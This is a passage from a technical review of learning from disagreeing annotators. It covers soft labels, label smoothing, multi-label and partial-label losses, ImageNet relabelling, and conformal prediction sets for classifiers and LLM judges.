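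Kohli found a similar pattern on 990 items that raters had marked as safe or unsafe, where three raters gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. He also tried adding a third of a vote to each of the three options before computing the shares, so that no option had a share of zero. This lowered the KL divergence with ten raters to 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 with all 100, but entropy correlation still lagged. His experiments used a fixed set of items, so they don't show whether a developer with money for 10,000 votes should buy ten on each of 1,000 comments or one on each of 10,000. He also used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, which a developer on a small budget could not do.

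Three raters per item is more typical, and the results for contested comments are then less encouraging. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each comment was sexist. Training two Arabic language models on soft labels left the quality of their yes-or-no decisions about the same. Their probabilities moved closer to the votes on contested comments but further away on unanimous ones, as they would if the models had become less confident about everything. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the soft-label models were less certain about the contested one 60% to 66% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for a simple model based on word counts and 50% for guessing. Three votes may be too few to teach a model which comments divide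 people, or the wording of a comment may reveal little about it.

### Label smoothing as a free substitute

A developer can soften labels without paying for any votes. Label smoothing takes a share α of the probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all the options, including the labeled one. With three options and α = 0.3, the labeled option has a target of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. If this worked as well as training on real votes, developers would have no reason to collect them.

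Kohli tried five values of the smoothing parameter α. The best reduced KL divergence from 0.226 with majority labels to 0.175, compared with 0.136 for soft labels based on real votes. Smoothing therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without using the vote proportions. However, it did not help the model recognise contested items. Entropy correlation was between 0.446 and 0.489 for all five values, compared with 0.487 for majority labels and 0.643 for soft labels. This is expected because smoothed targets are equally uncertain for every item, so they contain no information about which ones are contested.

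The average also combines very different results on contested and clear items. On the most contested third, heavy smoothing (α = 0.5) beat soft labels, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. On the clearest third, its divergence was 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 for soft labels. Smoothing can therefore get a developer a good part of the way to a less overconfident model, but a developer who wants the model to pass contested comments to a human moderator needs real votes.

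These scores compare the model with the same kind of votes it learned from, which might favour soft labels. Kohli checked this by training on 80 of the raters' votes and testing against the other 20. Entropy correlation was 0.577 with soft labels and at most 0.417 with smoothing. But the 20 came from the same pool as the 80, so the check doesn't show how well the model would match a different group of people.

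### Better labels or softer ones

Collecting more votes also corrects labels that were wrong, and this alone could make a model more accurate. Peterson and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of using the full spread of answers when they compared training on votes with training on the original labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* by training on three targets: the original label, the majority answer of new raters, and the full spread of the new answers. Comparing the first two targets measures the value of correcting labels, and comparing the last two measures the value of using the full spread instead of a single answer.

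About six raters labeled each image in two sets of digits. One set came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other consisted of artificial images that blend two digits, with labels generated by a model. The raters' majority answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the artificial ones.

On MNIST, correcting the labels changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.7 percentage points across three small networks. Softening them added 1.2 to 1.9 points on images where the raters agreed and 0.9 to 4.9 where they didn't, although many of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On the artificial digits, correction mattered more, adding 9.0 to 14.8 points on images where the new raters were unanimous. Softening then added another 4.0 to 7.1. On contested images, softening mostly added more than correction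 (4.4 to 6.3 points, compared with 0.7 to 4.4), presumably because those images often have no clear majority label to correct to.

A large gain in accuracy may come mostly from replacing bad original labels, but softening the labels has a separate effect, which is clearer in the model's probabilities. For the most capable of the three networks, KL divergence on contested MNIST images was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with corrected ones and 0.67 with soft ones. Pavlovic and colleagues chose simple digits and small networks to isolate these effects, and they warn against assuming the same results for medical images or text.

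### What the votes measure

Singh and colleagues make their claim only for legitimate disagreement, but real votes also contain mistakes. A soft label would include every label that Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators later rejected as their own error. The workers who labeled CIFAR-10H were told to click as quickly and accurately as possible. Some of their votes for "dog" on a clear picture of a cat are surely slips, and a model that fits the votes perfectly will learn how often people make them.

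The votes also depend on who the raters are. If half are American and half are Dutch, about half may find "William is such a Cheesehead!" derogatory, but the share may be closer to a tenth if nine in ten are American. The developer has to decide whose opinion the model should represent before either share can be the correct target. In the dataset of Arabic comments, each dialect had three raters, two men and one woman aged between 20 and 31, so a target of two-thirds "sexist" reflects the opinions of very few people.

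For some questions, opinion is the wrong thing to predict. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that a digit is a 7 if its writer meant a 7, even when most observers see a 1. If six in ten physicians suspect appendicitis but only three in ten such patients have it, a model trained with cross-entropy on the physicians' votes will learn to report 0.6, the probability that a physician will say "appendicitis", when the patient needs the probability of having it. Scans or surgical findings would be a better target where they exist. The claim that the distribution is the truth fits the curt comment best, because no later test can show which raters were right.

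### Shares that must sum to one

Suppose ten people answer the rainbow question, six with "red" and four with "blue". A model that matches these votes perfectly gives green a probability of 0, the same as brown. Asking more people would give green a share of the votes, but even if all seven colours were equally popular, each would have a target of only 1/7.

Better voting procedures don't remove the problem. Pavlovic and colleagues asked their raters about each digit separately, so a rater could accept both 1 and 7 for the same image. To make a soft label, they then had to scale each rater's answers to sum to one, which gave each of the two digits half a vote. The same target of 0.5 and 0.5 can therefore come from a rater who is sure that both answers are right or from one who is sure that only one is right but can't tell which. A target can mark both answers as fully right only if each option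 has its own probability and these don't have to sum to one.

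## The case for marking every acceptable answer

A multi-label target can mark every valid answer to an item. For the rainbow question, all seven colours get a 1 and brown gets a 0. The argument for such targets is that a model should learn that blue is correct even if few raters named it.

### One output per option

Developers train on such targets by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid for each option. The sigmoid converts that option's raw score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) without using the other scores, so red and blue can both have a probability of 0.98 if each has a score of 3.9.

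Training then treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, write as an average over the L options:

−(1/L) Σ [y(k) ln f(k) + (1 − y(k)) ln (1 − f(k))]

Here y(k) is 1 if option k is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and f(k) is the model's probability for it. The loss falls as f(k) approaches 1 for every acceptable option and 0 for every other option. If A and B are acceptable and C is not, a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.01 has a loss of (0.020 + 0.020 + 0.010)/3 = 0.017.

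The developer has to decide what a 1 means. For the patient with fever and abdominal pain, marking appendicitis, kidney infection and an inflamed gallbladder as 1 makes sense if a 1 means a diagnosis to consider, but if it means a disease the patient has, the same labels would mean the patient has all three. For the curt comment, marking both "toxic" and "not toxic" as 1 loses the six-to-four split in the votes.

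### When only one answer on the list is true

A list of labels can also mean that exactly one is right and nobody has recorded which. Learning from such lists is called partial-label learning. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) studied it using television series. A screenplay names the characters in a scene but doesn't match them to faces, so each face gets all of those names as labels.

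A model can still learn which name belongs to which character if characters appear with different people from scene to scene. If two characters always appear together, the model can't tell which name belongs to which. Cour and colleagues define the ambiguity degree, ε, as the highest probability that any particular wrong label accompanies the true one. They prove that a model's true error rate is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the rate at which it picks an answer outside the list. If ε is 0.5 and the model picks an unlisted name 3% of the time, it is wrong at most 6% of the time. On 16 episodes of *Lost*, their method had an error rate of 6% with eight characters to choose from and 13% with 32.

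One loss for naming faces raises the average score of the listed names, so the right name can score 2 and a wrong one −1. A "naive" loss, used for comparison, treats every listed label as correct and raises each score separately. That is the right way to train a model to name the colours of the rainbow, because every listed colour is correct, but it would be a mistake for faces, because only one listed name is correct.

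In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) add a case they call disjunctive supervision, in which any one of the listed answers will do. They imagine a model that finds routes through dangerous terrain. In partial-label learning, only one listed route is safe. In multi-label learning, the model must find every safe route. In disjunctive supervision, several routes are safe and the model needs only one. The training lists can look the same in all three cases, so the developer has to know which one applies.

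### Three losses for the same list

Many partial-label methods use a softmax and take the negative logarithm of the total probability on the list. Suppose again that A and B are acceptable and C is not, and that the model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The total for A and B is 0.99, so the partial-label loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.01, close to its minimum of 0. Cross-entropy against a soft label of 0.5 and 0.5 is −0.5 ln 0.98 − 0.5 ln 0.01 = 2.31, far above its minimum of 0.69. The table adds binary cross-entropy, which treats the three numbers as separate outputs:

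| Loss | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-label loss | 0.01 | 0.01 | impossible with a softmax |
| Cross-entropy, even split | 2.31 | 0.70 | impossible with a softmax |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1.55 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The partial-label loss is the same whether the model splits a given probability equally between A and B or puts all of it on A. In practice, training often concentrates it on A. Zombori and colleagues show that, when no other training examples counteract this effect, the acceptable option with the highest initial probability ends up with nearly all the probability. This happens because each training step raises an acceptable option's raw score in proportion to its current probability. If A starts at 0.4 and B at 0.2, A's score rises twice as fast as B's, and its lead grows.

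They propose a replacement called Libra loss. If P is the total probability on a list of n options, Libra loss is the average of −ln p(k) over those options, plus ln(1 − P). Its gradient raises every listed score by the same amount, so A stays twice as probable as B while both become more probable relative to C.

A user who asks for one colour of the rainbow loses nothing if the model always answers "red". Collapse onto one answer can do more harm when a model must search among many possible solutions. In *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving*, Zombori and Indruck (2025) trained a theorem prover on the proofs it had found, often several for one theorem. After five rounds of training on a set of 2,003 problems, the prover solved 1,136 with the partial-label loss, 1,170 with a loss that favours equal probabilities for all known proofs, and 1,205 with Libra loss. On a second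 set, it solved 566, 513 and 620 respectively. These figures come from single runs, and the results of shorter, repeated runs varied widely.

On a third set, training with the partial-label loss led to 278 solved problems after ten rounds, compared with 485 to 505 for the alternatives. It is unclear why the results differed so much, because hardly any of these problems had more than one known proof, and the partial-label and equal-probability losses are identical when there is only one.

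### Relabelling ImageNet

Researchers have tested the idea of several correct labels most thoroughly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its creators searched the internet for pictures of each category and asked people whether the category was present. A photograph found by searching for "monitor" could keep that label even if it also showed a desk, a lamp and a keyboard.

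Checking all 1,000 categories on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use to compare models, would take 50 million judgements. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) used models to propose labels instead. The researchers chose six models whose combined proposals included 97% of the labels that experts had given to a sample of 256 images. If all six models agreed with an image's original label, the researchers kept it. Five people judged the proposals for each of the other 24,889 images, and the researchers combined their answers with the Dawid and Skene model. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the remaining 3,163 images, which had no label left.

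Beyer and colleagues then counted a model's top answer as right if it matched any of the image's labels. A ResNet's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.9%, while that of the best single model, Noisy Student, rose from 88.4% to 90.6%, so the gap between them shrank from 12.3 to 7.6 points. The ranking changed little, though a few models that had been close together swapped ranks. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

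Models had made some of their progress on the old labels by learning which correct answer the original procedure tended to record. Photographs labeled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would have matched the original label on 29.9% of them, but two strong models matched it on 71.1%.

Beyer and colleagues also trained networks with sigmoids instead of a softmax. Accuracy on the new labels rose by 0.4 to 1.1 points across three networks and three training lengths, even though each training image still had only one label.

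*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined what strong models still got wrong. It started from a separate relabelling of 20,000 validation images, on which a model with 3 billion parameters made 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers found that for 298 of these, the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the reference labels were wrong. Their review raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. The paper's title refers to an image of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" and that the model called "bagel". The reviewers checked only answers that disagreed with the labels, so they would have missed any image on which the model agreed with a wrong label.

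They also found 797 validation images with exact copies in ImageNet's training set, all labeled differently there. Of the 331 copies they could check against lists of several labels, 219 had a training label that was also correct. Models were therefore trained on one correct label for many of these images and then scored against a different one.

More recent relabeling has narrowed the accuracy gap between models trained on ImageNet's labels and general-purpose models that take both text and images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabeled 31,250 of the validation images. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the leading model, EVA-02, stayed at about 90%. The top two models kept their places, but EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth and one version of SigLIP 2 rose from sixth to fourth. These scores are somewhat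 inflated, because Kisel and colleagues accepted any answer on the 4.3% of images that show none of the 1,000 categories.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) extended this work to all 50,000 images, excluding those without a valid category. It found that 33.3% of the images have several correct labels and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. With the new labels, three general-purpose models gained 5.1 to 6.1 points, while models trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2. Part of each gain comes from correcting wrong labels rather than from accepting several right ones.

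Accepting any listed label also makes an image with eight labels easier than an image with one. Volkov and colleagues therefore tested models on 38,628 crops that each contain a single labeled object. EVA-02 was 77.8% accurate on the crops and 91.4% accurate on whole images. The crops also remove context and include less prominent objects, so the difference isn't due only to the leniency of longer lists.

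### Marking emotions in a novel

The target for each option can also be the share of annotators who chose it. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three annotators marked up to three of eight emotions in each of 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. In one passage the old man says, "That's very kind of you." All three annotators chose trust, two also chose joy, and the third also chose sadness and surprise. The hard target is 1 for all four emotions, because at least one annotator chose each. The soft target is 1 for trust, 2/3 for joy, and 1/3 each for sadness and surprise. A third target also weights each choice by how intense the annotator thought the emotion was.

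Ohman and Koufakou trained the same language model, BERT, on each kind of target. They measured its yes-or-no decisions with F1, which falls when a model misses labels or adds extra ones, and its probabilities with binary cross-entropy against the soft targets:

| Training target | F1 (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Soft | 0.589 | 0.577 |
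| Soft, weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.548 |

Hard targets gave the best decisions as measured by F1, and soft targets gave probabilities closer to the annotators' vote shares. This is roughly as expected, since F1 needs yes-or-no reference labels and the hard targets supply them. The F1 advantage is also uncertain, because the researchers ran each experiment only once and limited the probability threshold for counting an emotion as present to values between 0.10 and 0.90. Both soft-target models did best at 0.10, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap.

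### Raters who tick more boxes

One of the three annotators marked a main emotion in only 184 passages, while the other two did so in 1,593 and 1,369. If a blank means "no emotion", this annotator's average F1 against either of the others was about 0.08, which is almost no agreement. On the 184 passages alone, it was 0.38 to 0.39. Ohman and Koufakou concluded that the annotator had not engaged much with the task, and they treated the blanks as missing answers. But a careful annotator who marked emotions sparingly could leave a similar pattern of blanks, and treating those as missing would discard real judgements. The same ambiguity can affect the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues use to check judges.

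The hard targets have the opposite weakness, because one generous annotator can add an emotion that the other two would reject. The Dawid and Skene model can correct for this. Beyer and colleagues found that it worked better than majority vote, which recovered only 71.8% of the labels that experts accepted.

Clearer instructions help too. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the lists depended on how hard each person looked for objects a few dozen pixels wide, so they changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. They found several correct labels on 33.3% of the images, while earlier relabelling projects had found them on 11.0% to 21.6%, so the number of labels counted as correct depends heavily on the procedure. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16% for ImageNet and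 48% for ImageNetV2, a test set whose creators tried to reproduce ImageNet's collection process. Different teams had relabelled the two sets, which may account for some of that difference.

### Correct answers missing from the list

Binary cross-entropy treats an unmarked option as wrong, so a model learns to reject any correct answer that the annotators missed. Suppose the options are the seven colours of the rainbow and brown, and each rater names just one colour, with all seven equally popular. Red is then marked one time in seven, so the loss is lowest when the model gives red a probability of 1/7, or about 0.14. A softmax would give the same result, so using a separate output for each option achieves little here unless the targets list more than one colour.

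Cole and colleagues trained image classifiers with one correct label marked per image and all others unknown. Ignoring the unmarked labels doesn't work, because a model can then reach a perfect loss by predicting that every label is correct. One of their remedies gives each unmarked label a weight of 1/(L − 1), so that together they count as much as the marked label. With eight options the weight is 1/7, and the best probability for red becomes (1/7) / (1/7 + 1/7 × 6/7) = 0.54, while the best probability for brown, which nobody names, stays at 0.

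Another of their methods estimates the missing labels during training. On PASCAL VOC 2012, an image collection with 20 categories, it performed about as well as ordinary training on complete labels, with a twentieth as many labels. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels*, treat unmarked labels as unknown rather than wrong, and use a loss that favors uncertain predictions for them.

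Missing labels do as much damage in a test, where changing the training loss can't help. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes, of which 221 were answers that no earlier model had given for those images. The reviewers judged that in 140 of those 221 cases the model was right or the reference label was wrong. When they tried a second model, 82 of its 198 new answers were also correct. A fixed list of answers therefore penalises a model for correct answers that earlier models did not give.

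Models can also help complete the lists. Kisel and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators about difficult images, and in about half of them the annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs. A person still has to check the model's answers, because the annotators did neither in the other half. Volkov and colleagues also warn that seeing a model's suggestions may influence the annotators.

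### Questions with no finite list

Nobody can list every valid proof or every program that works, so a developer can check each answer instead of comparing it with a list. A proof checker can accept a proof that nobody has seen before. The theorem prover in Zombori and Indruck's experiments learned from whichever valid proofs it had found.

A check can be too lenient or too strict. Zombori and colleagues describe a system that turns instructions into commands and checks them by running them. If the instruction is for Alice to move to the left of Bob, and position 1 happens to be on his left, "move to position 1" passes, even though it would fail if Bob stood somewhere else. The coding tests that OpenAI audited were too strict, because they rejected working programs that used a different function name.

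When no program can check the answer, as with most free text, a judge can decide whether it is acceptable. This works well for a request to name an animal that lives in the desert, because each answer can be checked against the facts, even though many are correct. It works less well for rating the toxicity of the curt comment, because the judge has to apply some standard of toxicity and may reject answers that are valid under another. A developer can also keep a list of acceptable answers and send only unlisted ones to a judge or a human reviewer. This reduces the number of answers that need checking, but any wrong answers on the list will continue to pass.

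## The case for prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a prediction set and guarantees the set's coverage, meaning how often it contains the reference label. A developer can't get this number just by marking every acceptable answer. Instead of a single best guess, a physician might prefer a list of diagnoses that contains the true one nine times in ten, because the list shows which diseases to test for. The method needs no retraining, and the guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the sets must then be larger.

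### Building a set from 19 patients

The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses a calibration set of labeled items that the developer kept out of training. Suppose a hospital has records of 19 earlier patients with fever and abdominal pain, and scans later confirmed each diagnosis. The hospital wants an error rate, α, of 10%.

The developer first scores each patient by how badly the model's prediction fits the confirmed diagnosis. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that diagnosis, so a probability of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3. She then sorts the scores and takes the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration patients. Here the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, or a probability of at least 0.15. If the model's probabilities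 for that patient are 0.55 for appendicitis, 0.24 for kidney infection, 0.17 for an inflamed gallbladder and 0.04 for food poisoning, the set contains the first three.

The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, which is still unknown. If nothing sets this patient apart from the other 19, that score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The set contains the true diagnosis whenever its score is among the lowest 18 of the 20, so the probability that it does is 18/20, or 90%.

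The rule uses n + 1 instead of n to count the new patient, which matters most in small samples. With ten calibration patients, the ninth smallest score would give coverage of only 9/11, or 82%, so the rule takes the tenth. With eight or fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and the set has to include every diagnosis. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, also state that if no two scores are equal, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 95% with 19 calibration patients.

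### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about ranks requires the calibration items and the new item to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same whatever order they are in. Exchangeability fails if the 19 patients were adults and the new one is a child, or if the hospital has since started sending its clear cases elsewhere.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. If 80% of patients are easy and their sets always contain the true diagnosis, the sets for the other 20% can omit it half the time, and coverage is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, measured how uneven coverage can be. On ImageNet photographs, one conformal method had average coverage of 94%, but when they grouped the sets by size, the worst group had coverage of zero for every network they tested.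 Such a group may contain very few images, so the average can stay high.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. By that formula, about 8% of calibration sets of 19 patients would lead to coverage below 80%. With 1,000 patients, coverage would usually be within two percentage points of the target.

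### Calibrating on majority labels

A scan can confirm a diagnosis, but no test can confirm that a curt comment is toxic, so developers often calibrate on the majority label. The guarantee then applies only to majority labels. Suppose raters split six to four for "toxic" on every comment, and the model correctly gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6. Every calibration score is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. "Not toxic" has a score of 0.6, which is above the resulting cutoff of 0.4, so every set contains only "toxic". These sets always contain the majority label, but they contain a randomly chosen rater's answer only 60% of the time.

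*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) found this gap in dermatology. The test set had 1,949 cases, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case. The paper turned these rankings into probabilities by giving each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and so on, then scaling the totals to sum to one. If a case had one dermatologist, who ranked only eczema and then psoriasis, the probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3.

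The researchers aimed for 73% coverage, close to the share of cases in which the classifier's three most probable conditions included the dermatologists' top choice. Sets calibrated on the top choice alone contained only 62% of the dermatologists' probability on average. Such sets could omit melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, even when dermatologists had listed it.

### Sampling several labels

Stutz and colleagues' remedy is Monte Carlo conformal prediction. For each calibration item, the developer draws labels at random from the experts' distribution, much as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did for training, and then calibrates on all the drawn labels. With ten draws per case, the dermatology sets reached the 73% target on average, but their mean size rose from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

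When one label is drawn per calibration item, the ordinary guarantee holds for drawn labels, because each calibration item has one label from the same distribution as the new item's. Coverage then depends heavily on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per item reduces this variation, but each calibration item then appears several times and the new item only once, so the items are no longer exchangeable. Stutz and colleagues could prove coverage of only 1 − 2α in this case, which is 80% when the error rate α is 10% and 46% when it is 27%, as in the dermatology study.

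The factor of two comes from averaging p-values. In split conformal prediction, an option's p-value is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own, and the set keeps every option whose p-value is above α. A true label's p-value is 0.1 or lower at most 10% of the time, but the average of two p-values can be that low more often. Suppose the first is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second equals 0.2 minus the first when the first is below 0.2 and equals the first otherwise. The second is then also spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the average is exactly 0.1 whenever the first is below 0.2, so with α = 0.1 the set would miss the true label 20% of the time.

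This arrangement is contrived, and Stutz and colleagues observed coverage close to 1 − α in practice. Gauthier and colleagues found the same and call the reason an open problem. A developer who needs to prove the stronger guarantee can get very close to it by setting aside part of the calibration data for a correction, as Stutz and colleagues show. Walls and colleagues had too few galaxy images for that, so they used each option's largest p-value instead of the average. This restores the 1 − α guarantee, because the largest p-value can be below α only if all of them are. An option therefore stays in the set if any draw would have kept it, so the sets can only grow.

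### Averaging e-values instead

Gauthier and colleagues restore coverage of 1 − α by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. For example, it reaches 10 or more at most 10% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed 1.

The e-value is the new item's score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores, including its own. Dividing every score by that average gives values that average exactly 1. Under exchangeability, the new item's value is equally likely to be any of these, so its expected value is 1. The developer computes one e-value for each set of drawn labels and averages them. The average is still an e-value, no matter how the draws depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. An option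 stays in the set if its averaged e-value is below 1/α.

This bound is cautious. Suppose the score is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the label, and the 19 calibration scores average 0.3. With α at 10%, an option's e-value reaches 10 only when its score reaches 5.7, so the set excludes only options to which the model gives a probability of about 0.003 or less.

The e-value sets in the experiments were also larger than necessary. Gauthier and colleagues used the 857 images in CIFAR-10H for which at least two categories each had at least 10% of the votes. For a target of 70%, e-value sets had coverage of about 90%, while averaging p-values gave smaller sets with coverage close to 70%. Averaging p-values with α set to 15% would guarantee 70% under the weaker theorem and give about 85% in practice, so the older method is still useful despite its weaker guarantee.

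### One drawn label is not the valid set

All these guarantees, including the e-value one, concern a single label drawn for the new item. If 90% of raters say A and 10% say B, the set {A} contains a label drawn at random from their answers 90% of the time. It therefore meets a 90% target exactly but always omits B, even if B is defensible. If all the raters name red as a colour of the rainbow, the set {red} has 100% coverage but omits six correct answers.

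Sets can also omit popular answers, since the target applies to the average over items. A set for the curt comment may leave out "not toxic", which has 40% of the votes, if the sets for clear comments bring the average up to the target. Stutz and colleagues show this with images that contain up to two handwritten digits. They drew labels evenly from the digits in each image and met a 90% target, but in one example the set contained only one of the two digits present.

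For the patient with abdominal pain, the guarantee should cover a single label, provided that label comes from a scan and not from physicians' opinions. Experts may also give the same answer even when they are unsure. Walls and colleagues asked astronomers to sort 1,256 images of radio galaxies into three types. Several said they defaulted to one type, FRII, when an image was too blurred to classify. Blurred images could therefore get unanimous votes, and labels drawn from those votes would make the prediction sets too small. The same images can't provide a clearer view of these galaxies, so the researchers could not check how much this reduced coverage.

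Some researchers build sets that are guaranteed to cover the distribution of answers rather than a single answer drawn from it. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) describes sets of distributions. One set might contain every split between two answers from 50–50 to 70–30. When the calibration data come from a limited number of annotators, the guarantee applies to the distribution of votes from such a group, and it extends to the underlying distribution only under further assumptions. Caprio et al. (2025), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, build similar regions and report smaller prediction sets than classical conformal prediction produces.

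A developer who has a complete list of valid answers for each calibration item can make a stronger guarantee, that a new item's set contains all its valid answers with a probability of at least 1 − α. She scores each item by its worst-fitting valid answer and calibrates as before. The guarantee holds because the argument about ranks also applies to the worst-fitting answer. The sets may become very large, because one obscure but correct answer can determine an item's score.

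### Bounding the share of valid answers missed

Conformal risk control is less demanding. It bounds the average of a loss that the developer chooses, such as the share of an item's valid answers that the set omits. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise as the set grows. The developer picks the smallest sets for which

(total loss on the calibration items + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new item is then at most α. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) explains that the term B/(n + 1) allows for the worst loss that the new item could add. The guarantee requires exchangeability, as before.

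With 19 items, an error rate of 10% and a maximum loss of 1 per item, the total loss across the items can be at most 1. Suppose a cutoff omits two of the seven colours for the rainbow question and one of three acceptable answers to another question. The total is 2/7 + 1/3 = 0.62, which is low enough. A stricter cutoff that also drops "not toxic" from a comment with two acceptable labels adds 1/2, which raises the total to 1.12 and exceeds the limit. If each item has only one reference label, the loss is 0 or 1, so the rule allows one miss among the 19 items. The cutoff is then the 18th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction.

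This guarantee fits the rainbow question better than a guarantee about one drawn label, because a set that contains only red now has a loss of 6/7. But it limits only the average loss, so the sets for one item in ten could omit every valid answer if the others omitted none. It also requires complete lists of valid answers. If annotators never marked blue as correct, leaving it out adds no loss, and the relabelling of ImageNet showed how often such lists have gaps. A set of all possible options has no loss, so set size has to be controlled separately.

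### Judges that give ranges or decline to choose

According to Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers have mostly applied conformal prediction to language models on multiple-choice questions. Their paper, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, extends it to judges that rate texts. They tested nine methods that turn a judge's rating on a scale from 1 to 5 into a range. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a target of 90%, one standard method had coverage of 91% to 94% on four qualities of news summaries. The ranges averaged 1.15 points wide for factual consistency but 2.87 for coherence, which is most of the distance from 1 to 5.

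Some other methods fell well short of their target coverage. One had coverage of only 69% to 79% on four sets of about 200 reasoning answers each. Sheng and colleagues split the items at random and averaged over 30 splits, so a difference between calibration and test items can't explain the shortfall, which must come from how the method was designed or fitted.

For the summaries, the reference was the average of three people's ratings. If they gave 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4, and a range from 3.7 to 4.3 contains the average but none of the ratings. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines ranges from several judges, which may make the result less dependent on one model.

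Judges that compare two responses have fewer possible outputs. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control*, a positive score favors response A and a negative score favors B. If the judge's score is far enough from zero, the set is {A} or {B}. Otherwise it is {A, B}, which the system counts as abstention. {A, B} could mean that the judge can't identify the better response or that neither is better.

Developers also need to know which verdicts an error rate refers to. If a judge gives verdicts on half of all pairs, a guarantee that at most 10% of all pairs get a wrong verdict still allows 20% of its verdicts to be wrong. *SCOPE* (2026) bounds the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives, which is more useful to someone who will act on them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bounds the same rate but sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, so the judge answers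 more of them. Its observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees from two responses to longer lists by first narrowing the list to a smaller set, then picking one response when that is safe.

In all of this work, an error means disagreement with a reference verdict, even when people are divided between the two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* leaves subjective tasks, where such divisions are likely to be common, to future work.

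### Does a large set mean an ambiguous item?

*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) states that a larger prediction set should reflect greater uncertainty about the true label. If large sets identified ambiguous items, a website could, for example, send every comment with the set {toxic, not toxic} to a human moderator.

There is a theorem in its favour. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) gives a minimum for the average set size, based on H, the average entropy of the label once the input is known:

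average size ≥ exp(H − h(α) − α ln(K − 1))

Here K is the number of options, h(α) is the entropy of a split between α and 1 − α, and α is below 1/2. If raters split equally between two labels on every comment, H is 0.69 and h(0.1) is 0.33, so any model's sets must contain at least 1.44 labels on average.

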